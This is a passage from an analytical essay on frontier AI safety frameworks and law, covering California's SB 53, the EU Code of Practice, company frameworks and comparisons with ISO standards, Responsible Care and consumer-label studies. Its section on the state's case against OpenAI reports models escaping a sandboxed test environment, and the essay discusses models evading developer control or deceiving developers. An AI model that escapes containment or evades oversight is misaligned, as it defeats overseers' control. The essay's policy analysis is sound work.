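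Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their models' risks and how they manage those risks. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used SB 53 to put some of these recommendations into law.

California's legislature openly took the framework format from the companies. It declared in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. It added that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the state needed mandatory, standardised reporting.

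To answer opponents, legislators narrowed the bill before passing it:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

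Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry groups Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described it as a blueprint for other states. His objection to SB 1047 still applies in part, because SB 53 also leaves out smaller models, however dangerous they are.

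### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and explain why.

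The law requires companies to address ten subjects but doesn't set a standard for any of them. For example, a company has to describe its approach to outside evaluation, but the law doesn't specify how many tests evaluators must run or how much access they must have. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

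Other duties provide some evidence of whether a company follows its framework. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report violations.

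A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The percentage would be far smaller for the largest developers, although a court could penalise several violations.

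### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk both by the size of the harm and by how a model contributes to it. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
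- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's activities or model must contribute materially to the harm. The law excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so its lawful military use of a model doesn't count. It also excludes falls in share value, and harm from a combination of programs if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm.

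Another exclusion covers information that the public can already find in a similar form, as long as the source isn't a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, like those that run chatbots). A developer can cite a textbook or a website to claim this exclusion, but not a competitor's chatbot. By contrast, OpenAI and Google can both consider competitors' models when they judge how much risk their own models add.

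The law's minimums of $1 billion in damage or 50 victims are far lower than OpenAI's bar for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of victims. But the legal definition is narrower in other ways, because it covers only harm caused through the routes it lists. If human hackers used a model to plan a cyberattack and supervised it throughout, the attack probably wouldn't qualify, even if it caused $5 billion in damage. By contrast, OpenAI and Google both have cybersecurity thresholds for models that help human attackers.

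The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. Millions of small frauds would probably not count, although theft by false pretences is on the list. Mass persuasion and automated AI research are not on the list, and automated AI research matters only if it leads to one of the listed events.

The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes propaganda, deepfakes, biased systems and lost jobs at some length before it explains the definition. A reader could easily come away expecting the bill to cover many dangers that it leaves out.

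### The European Code of Practice and other states

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

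The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show its compliance in another way. OpenAI signed that summer, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, while Meta refused. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the voluntary frameworks in structure.

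The Code specifies four systemic risks that every such framework must address: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include public mental health and non-consensual intimate images. A company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk in these areas, but only after considering them. SB 53 has no similar requirement to look beyond its list.

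The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose these fines on providers of general-purpose models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in late May 2026, when CIO Dive reported that it would also require outside audits. California had dropped that requirement from its bill.

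### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents to meet legal requirements. OpenAI states that its Frontier Governance Framework is both its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU.

The new document uses language from the laws. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its description of loss of control repeats California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. The systemic risk definition leaves out serious injuries, which count towards the 50 victims under California's SB 53, but OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it means to cover every catastrophic risk under that law.

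OpenAI changed its thresholds much less than its definition of harm. It uses three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons describes the same help to novices as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and the third tier for cyber offence repeats most of the wording of the Critical threshold. Keeping the same threshold for a much smaller harm may be reasonable for biological weapons, since an infectious agent that killed a hundred people could go on to kill thousands. The reasoning is less obvious for cyberattacks, and OpenAI doesn't explain it.

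OpenAI's new document covers harmful manipulation because the EU Code requires it, but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and doesn't describe any levels of manipulative ability. It estimates how likely and severe the harm might be for the other three risks, but hasn't begun to do so for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand, and it took a similar view when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

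The Code's wider search for risks hasn't visibly added any either. OpenAI's public document lists only the four risks the Code specifies, though the full version it wrote for the EU may contain more.

Anthropic uses "separate compliance frameworks" to address the definitions in laws such as SB 53, according to the footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning. For example, Anthropic must address autonomous cyberattacks in its SB 53 compliance framework because the law covers them, even though its voluntary framework has no row for cyberattacks.

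Google expanded its existing document instead, adding a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. The new tier may bring the framework closer to California's definition, but Google's list of changes doesn't give a legal reason for it. Google may have added it because it expected models to pose smaller dangers before larger ones.

### One incident under six definitions

The table shows whether an incident that kills 200 people and causes $5 billion in property damage would count under each definition, depending on its cause. The three possible causes are a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, a cyberattack by human hackers using a model, and a chemical attack by people with expert-level help from a model. The answers are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a court or a company.

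| Definition | Model attacks by itself | Hackers use the model | Chemical attack with the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| EU Code, systemic risk | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
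| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the lower tier |

OpenAI's two documents lead to opposite answers because their figures differ so much. The incident is too small on both counts under the Preparedness Framework, unless it also gravely injured thousands of people. Anthropic's answer depends on whether the attack destabilised a global system, such as a major payments network.

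Google doesn't define severe harm in figures, so outsiders can't tell whether 200 deaths would count as severe. If they didn't, Google's lower tier would probably cover the chemical attack. Google has no lower tier for cyberattacks, so the cyberattack by human hackers would then fall outside its levels. A model that attacked by itself might instead reach the lower level for evading human control.

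These definitions determine what counts as a disaster, but companies base their safeguards on what a model can do. A model that could carry out the attack in the first column might well have reached High under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI would then have to protect it. The "No" in the table means only that this harm wouldn't by itself have been a reason to track cyberattacks.

The differences matter most when someone assumes a term means the same thing in two documents. If Anthropic reported that a model posed little catastrophic risk under its scaling policy, a California official could not conclude that it posed little catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the law's definition includes much smaller disasters.

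### Whether companies wanted their frameworks to become law

The companies hoped that lawmakers would learn from their frameworks. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it wanted its approach to be "exportable" and hoped to offer a "prototype" for other companies. It also hoped potentially to inform regulators about best practices, and thought its policy might offer lessons for regulation in the long term. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, also said that one of the original goals was to give lawmakers tested practices.

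California's legislature cited the voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice, much as Anthropic had hoped lawmakers would use them. Anthropic also supported the bill, although that doesn't show what other companies wanted.

Anthropic has since limited the purpose of its own policy, saying in version 3.4, from July 2026, that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but isn't designed to cover them all. It also argues that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

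These statements are compatible, because a company can want lawmakers to copy its methods without wanting a court to enforce every sentence it has written. Anthropic might reasonably fear that a policy written partly as aspirations would become harder to use if lawyers had to review each one. OpenAI wants to use the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it needs to be able to revise the text as it learns.

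SB 53 goes beyond the hope in Anthropic's early policy that lawmakers would learn from the frameworks in one respect. It requires each company to write its own rules and follow them, whereas California could have used those lessons to write and enforce rules itself. This gives legal force to a company's wording, but the company can choose which document contains that wording.

### Which document a court could enforce

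SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company put a promise to pause training into its SB 53 framework and then broke that promise, the Attorney General could ask a court for a penalty. But the company could end the duty by amending the framework. It would have to publish and justify a material change, without needing the state's permission. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from removing its old promise to pause, even if that promise had been in such a framework.

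The choice of document affects disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, in May 2026, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law. That document has no equivalent of the disputed clause on safeguards against misalignment. In it, OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model and how it will be used.

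The Attorney General might argue that the Preparedness Framework is still binding. SB 53 defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them, and OpenAI says its two documents "together" describe its practices. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which document that is. No court appears to have decided the question. OpenAI's reply seems stronger for duties found only in the Preparedness Framework, because a company that uses a separate document to promise more than the law requires isn't obviously agreeing to make the extra promises enforceable.

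A voluntary document can still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company could therefore break the law by claiming in a blog post to have safeguards it had never built. It would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. That defence might cover a disagreement over an ambiguous clause, but not an invented test result.

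OpenAI's legal document may also cover fewer risks from internal use than SB 53 requires. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks from models that get around oversight. OpenAI writes that its document covers internal models "in some cases", and only for risks from getting around oversight. That would leave out, for example, an employee who used an unreleased model to help make a chemical weapon, though OpenAI may deal with this risk through its security rules.

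### The case against OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into cybersecurity incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The investigation is apparently not about OpenAI's framework. In the announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models didn't carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

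Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit is based on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta could use these older laws because SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties rather than replacing them.

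SB 53 does not clearly cover the breach itself. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A theft of test answers doesn't meet that standard. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion might not apply. But it is unclear whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deception.

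A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework might be easier to make. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published less than two months before the breach, OpenAI wrote that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited access to outside networks. The July models got out of such an environment. OpenAI could answer that promising to isolate its models did not guarantee that the isolation would never fail. Bonta's office alleges that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable", which would bear on whether OpenAI kept that promise.

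Frameworks could also serve as evidence in the lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times quotes Bonta's office as saying that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". To show what OpenAI knew, the state could point to the company's capability ratings and its 2025 warning that capable models might get past its isolated environments. A careful description of a danger could then count against the company that wrote it, even if the company had promised nothing about that danger.

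SB 53's future also depends on the federal government. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to block state AI safety laws, according to CBS News.

### Whether the law encourages vaguer promises

A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to have outside evaluators test every model for at least four weeks, while another promises to consult outside experts when appropriate. If both give evaluators two weeks, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Because the state sets no minimum length for a test, SB 53 would expose only the developer that promised more to a penalty.

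OpenAI's two documents provide some evidence of this effect. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it "will" work with third parties to evaluate models under certain conditions, while in the Frontier Governance Framework it writes that it "may" obtain input from outside experts. The missing clause on misalignment is also some evidence of the effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer document, including which changes it needs.

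The newer document is vaguer only in places, however. In it, OpenAI says that covered models undergo a set of tests before release, and that it won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. It commits to assessing the whole document at least once every 12 months and to publishing material changes within 30 days. Both deadlines match those in SB 53. The wording is precise on subjects where the law sets precise requirements, and loosest where the law requires only a description.

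Two documents from one company can't show that the law caused the difference. OpenAI may simply have wanted a shorter text for officials. The vaguer wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the Google and xAI frameworks also dates from August and September 2025, before Newsom signed the bill. Google and xAI might have been preparing for regulation, but neither gave that as a reason.

Keeping legal compliance and voluntary policy in separate documents may limit the damage. If Anthropic's lawyers can make its compliance framework cautious, its researchers can keep the voluntary policy ambitious and change it as they learn. But the most detailed promises are then in the document that is hardest to enforce. A customer who knows that California requires companies to follow their frameworks could read in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI requires a particular safeguard, and easily conclude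 that the state enforces that requirement.

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive for vagueness by setting minimum standards, so that a company couldn't avoid liability by promising less. The EU Code does this to some extent by requiring every signatory to address harmful manipulation. OpenAI responded by adding the risk to its document, but it set no capability level that could trigger stronger safeguards, so an official would have little to enforce.

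## Comparison with other voluntary standards

Companies in many industries voluntarily follow standards for quality, security or safety. The most widely used come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes some of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO/IEC 27001 information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, the development and use of AI. All three are management-system standards, which describe the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation should have.

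### What an ISO certificate covers

A company that wants to be certified to an ISO standard hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The body's auditors read the company's records and interview its staff. If the company meets the standard, it gets a certificate that usually lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

A company seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification chooses which part of its business to have certified, and the certificate states that scope. Suppose a software firm gets a certificate for the payroll service it runs from Dublin, but not for the chatbot another team builds in Singapore. Someone who sees "ISO 27001 certified" on the firm's website may well assume that the chatbot is covered, but can check by reading one line of the certificate.

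Within that scope, the company must justify leaving out any of the security controls listed in ISO/IEC 27001's annex. SaferAI's graders look for similar justifications in AI safety frameworks, but no common standard requires companies to give them.

A certificate applies to a process, not a product, so a factory with an ISO 9001 certificate can still make a bad kettle, though it should have a routine for noticing and correcting the fault. The rules for certification bodies don't allow companies to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because shoppers might think the auditor had approved the product.

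An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether a company assesses the risks of its AI systems and makes someone responsible for them, but would not determine whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen. A company could therefore be certified without having any capability thresholds.

Among the frameworks, the closest equivalent to an ISO audit is the outside review of Anthropic's compliance, which also looks at procedures. But Anthropic's reviewer checks the company against its own policy, while ISO auditors apply the same standard to every company. A weakness of both arrangements is that the company usually chooses and pays the reviewer.

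### NIST's broader framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as emphasising principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability, security and privacy.

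The NIST framework is much broader than a frontier framework. An employer could use it to check whether a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, a harm far less severe than those OpenAI's framework covers. But NIST sets no capability thresholds, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and doesn't certify organisations. When a company says it follows the NIST framework, its customers learn which questions it asks, but not which findings would lead it to hold back a product.

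| | ISO/IEC 27001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The same for every company | The same for every organisation | Each company writes its own |
| Who sets the scope | The company, within the standard's rules | The organisation | The company |
| Where to find the scope | On the certificate | Wherever the organisation records it | In clauses throughout the document |
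| Who checks | An independent certification body | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | Mainly the company, with some outside review |
| AI capability thresholds | None | None | In nine of the twelve METR compared |

Frontier developers would need no new science to adopt the ISO practice of stating scope in one place. OpenAI, for example, could begin each safety report with a short statement of the risks it tested for, the model version, and the uses the results apply to. Outside certification would be harder to introduce, because auditors would first need a common standard to audit against.

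### The Oxford comparison

ISO also publishes standards for managing risk. ISO 31000 applies to any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI, and ISO 14971 covers medical devices. In an October 2025 memo, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared standards like these with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The biggest difference in scope is that the standards prescribe a procedure for finding risks without listing them, while the frameworks mostly list risks and give little detail about how the company would find others. A company using ISO 31000 has to look at its operations, the people it might affect and the limits of its own knowledge. If it misses an obvious danger, an outsider can object that it didn't follow the procedure properly, whereas a company whose frontier framework omits the same danger can reply that it was never in scope.

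The standards also begin with the product's intended use. The maker of an insulin pump knows roughly who will use it and what could go wrong. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer can't follow this step in the same way. The memo suggests this step would work better for a company's internal use of its own models, where the company knows the setting. The frameworks require relatively little at that stage.

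Some industries set numerical limits on risk. In aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. AI companies usually describe a scenario instead. According to the memo, it is also unclear whether the levels within one framework represent similar amounts of risk. For example, OpenAI uses "High" for both biology and cybersecurity, but a High model may not be equally dangerous in both.

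ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar earlier device, but only after systematically working out how the differences could create new hazards. AI companies also rely on results from earlier models, but according to the memo, it is unclear whether they examine the differences this carefully. The rule would help most with fine-tuned models, which can gain skills that the original model lacked.

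The frameworks are ahead of the standards in other ways. Some companies run quick tests for early signs of a dangerous capability and do a deeper assessment if they find any, a practice that general risk standards rarely include. Some frameworks also provide for outside experts to attack a model's safeguards. Companies can also revise their frameworks quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while ISO reviews its standards every five years.

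The memo compares documents, so it can't show that a company following ISO 31000 would have safer models. Three of its contributors work at SaferAI, which also judges frameworks by the practices of older industries, so the memo is not fully independent support for SaferAI's low grades. It recommends keeping the frameworks' specific tests and adding the standards' more systematic search for risks.

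### The chemical industry's code

An industry can also write its own code, and the chemical industry's is one of the most studied. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

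*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but didn't set targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. A board member described the industry association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

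King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. US law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

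Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test, comparing each company with itself over time, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about the claim that Responsible Care slowed improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped improvement up.

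Their explanation is that membership could act as a "smoke screen". If every company displays the same code and outsiders can't see who follows it, a heavy polluter gets the same credit as a careful company. They suggest a code may need penalties, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each company.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry as a whole fell by nearly half. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

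### Later studies of Responsible Care

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion with data up to 2001. It estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-members' plants.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Member plants had more accidents on average, but members also tended to run more dangerous plants. To separate the effect of membership from that difference, they needed a factor that made a company more likely to join without affecting its accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required cuts to those pollutants, so a company with a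 large share had to make fewer additional changes to join a programme that asked for the same cuts.

The slide deck *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. The result is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak by the usual standards, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

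The estimated size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researchers estimate that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.3 accidents of any kind per 100 plants a year, but 6.7 accidents of the kinds the codes addressed. The second figure can't be larger, because it counts only some of the accidents included in the first. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme helped than of how much it helped.

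Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what companies stood to gain. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs, and a company can often prevent accidents by getting managers to pay attention. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and some of the pollutants weren't regulated.

If that is right, a code without sanctions works best when it requires something already in a company's interest. Frontier frameworks contain some promises that meet this condition and some that don't. Companies already have a reason to protect a model's weights from theft, because the weights are their most valuable asset. Delaying a model while competitors release theirs is expensive, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause fits this pattern, although one case is little evidence for it.

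### Whether outside checks fixed the code

In 2002, the industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to get certification from an outside auditor. King had argued for such changes. He writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation.

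The results of the 2005 change are less clear than that advice suggests. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. A preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that certification reduced members' emissions relative to other plants' but didn't change how quickly members' emissions were falling.

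One possible reason is that the auditors certified a management system, as with an ISO certificate, so a company could pass by having the right procedures even if its emissions didn't fall. An outside reviewer who checks only whether an AI company followed its framework might do equally little to reduce the danger from its models.

The programme may have been more successful at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The pollution studies show that a code can reassure people about an industry without making its members cleaner, though investors or customers may have had good reason to be reassured in this case, since accidents might have become less likely.

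The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports that in 2024 its members' employee safety record was more than four times better than the US manufacturing average. That figure can't show how much Responsible Care contributed, because chemical companies outside the programme also do better than the average manufacturer.

Frontier frameworks resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, in that companies mostly assess themselves and face no penalty for breaking a purely voluntary promise. But each AI company writes its own framework, whereas Responsible Care had a common text. Researchers could also check the chemical companies' results, because the government collected emissions data from both members and non-members. Nobody collects comparable data on how much a company's models add to the risk of a pandemic, and almost all the leading US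 developers have frameworks, which leaves hardly any without one for comparison.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which they think may have worked better because a government regulator backed it. In one case, the industry body passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. Under California's law, the Attorney General could play a similar role for the compliance frameworks, though the penalties are much smaller than the cost of closing a nuclear plant.

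### What people think a privacy policy promises

Nearly every website has a privacy policy, which describes how the company collects, uses and shares people's data. A policy can allow the company to sell the data to anyone who pays, but many Americans believe that having a policy means the company won't sell it.

*Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brings together six national surveys of US internet users from 2003 to 2015. The 2005 survey, for example, asked whether a privacy policy means that a site does not share users' information with other websites and companies. It doesn't mean that, but 71% of those who gave an answer said it did. Across the six surveys, between 54% and 73% got the question wrong.

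The wording varied, so only the surveys of 2009, 2012 and 2015 are closely comparable. The question in those three was whether a site with a policy needs the user's permission to share information. Turow and his co-authors report that the share of people who answered wrongly fell over time, but they left out people who weren't sure. The last column below includes them, using the study's sample sizes.

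| Survey | Wrong, among those who gave an answer | Wrong, among everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 73% | about 62% |
| 2012 | 65% | about 53% |
| 2015 | 63% | about 58% |

On the second measure, most people were still wrong in every survey, and the results did not steadily improve. People with more education and higher incomes did better, though the researchers' model predicted that more than half of them would be wrong.

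Turow told the Pew Research Center, which ran one of the surveys, that many people don't read the policies but "simply look at the label", and take "privacy policy" to mean a policy of protecting privacy.

A later survey shows why it matters to separate people who misread something from people who don't know. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, asked 2,014 US adults whether HIPAA, the federal law on health information, stops health apps from selling users' data to marketers. It does not, because the law's scope is narrower than its subject suggests. Although 82% failed to answer correctly, 45% said they didn't know and only about 37% held the wrong belief.

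The term "safety framework" could mislead in the same way as "privacy policy", since a reader might take it to mean that the company has made its models safe. The surveys make this plausible but don't show how common it is, because people see privacy policies constantly and have had years to form an idea of what they are, while probably few have heard of a frontier safety framework.

### The organic cookie experiment

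Most people in the privacy surveys hadn't read the document, but the participants in *The "organic" path to obesity?* (Schuldt and Schwarz, 2010) had the relevant fact in front of them. Schuldt and Schwarz showed 114 students a nutrition label for either ordinary Oreo cookies or Oreos "made with organic flour and sugar". Both labels gave 160 calories per serving, and the instructions drew attention to the number.

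The students then rated the cookies' calories compared with other brands, from 1 (fewer) to 7 (more). The average was 5.17 for the ordinary cookies and 3.94 for the organic ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss*, 38% thought the organic cookies had fewer calories than other brands, compared with 12% for the ordinary ones. Students also thought people could eat the organic cookies more often.

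In a second experiment, 214 students read about a woman who wanted to lose weight and was thinking of skipping her evening run. They were slightly more willing to excuse her if she had chosen an organic dessert instead of an ordinary one, with averages of 5.42 and 4.99 out of 7. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the students were about as lenient when she had eaten no dessert, so the experiment is weak evidence that the organic label had much effect on views about exercise.

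Schwarz and other colleagues later reported a similar effect for ethical claims such as fair trade, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie*. Schuldt also worked on those studies, so they extend the finding but don't independently replicate it.

The cookie experiment suggests that stating a standard's scope correctly may not stop readers from drawing conclusions beyond it. The students had just read the calorie count, and a favourable word about how the cookies were made still affected their judgment. An AI company could likewise write that its framework covers only a few severe risks, and some readers might still think better of how its chatbot treats children.

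Students quickly rating a snack are not very representative of the people who usually read frameworks. A journalist or official has more time, more at stake and often a colleague to check the work. Mistakes in news coverage of OpenAI's framework show that professionals also misread scope, but at least one of those mistakes looks more like confusion between documents than a favourable impression of one subject spreading to another.

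### The White House commitments

The closest comparison is with the voluntary commitments to the White House that Ipsos asked Americans about. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing, security and research on social risks. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The scope of the White House commitments depended on when a company signed. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. If that model was weak, the September version could cover a new model that the July version would have left out. The phrase "signed the White House commitments" doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

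Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

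The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. A zero on a question means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything.

This matters most for the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each scored at most two of the three points, and the average would be under 21% even if all five had scored two.

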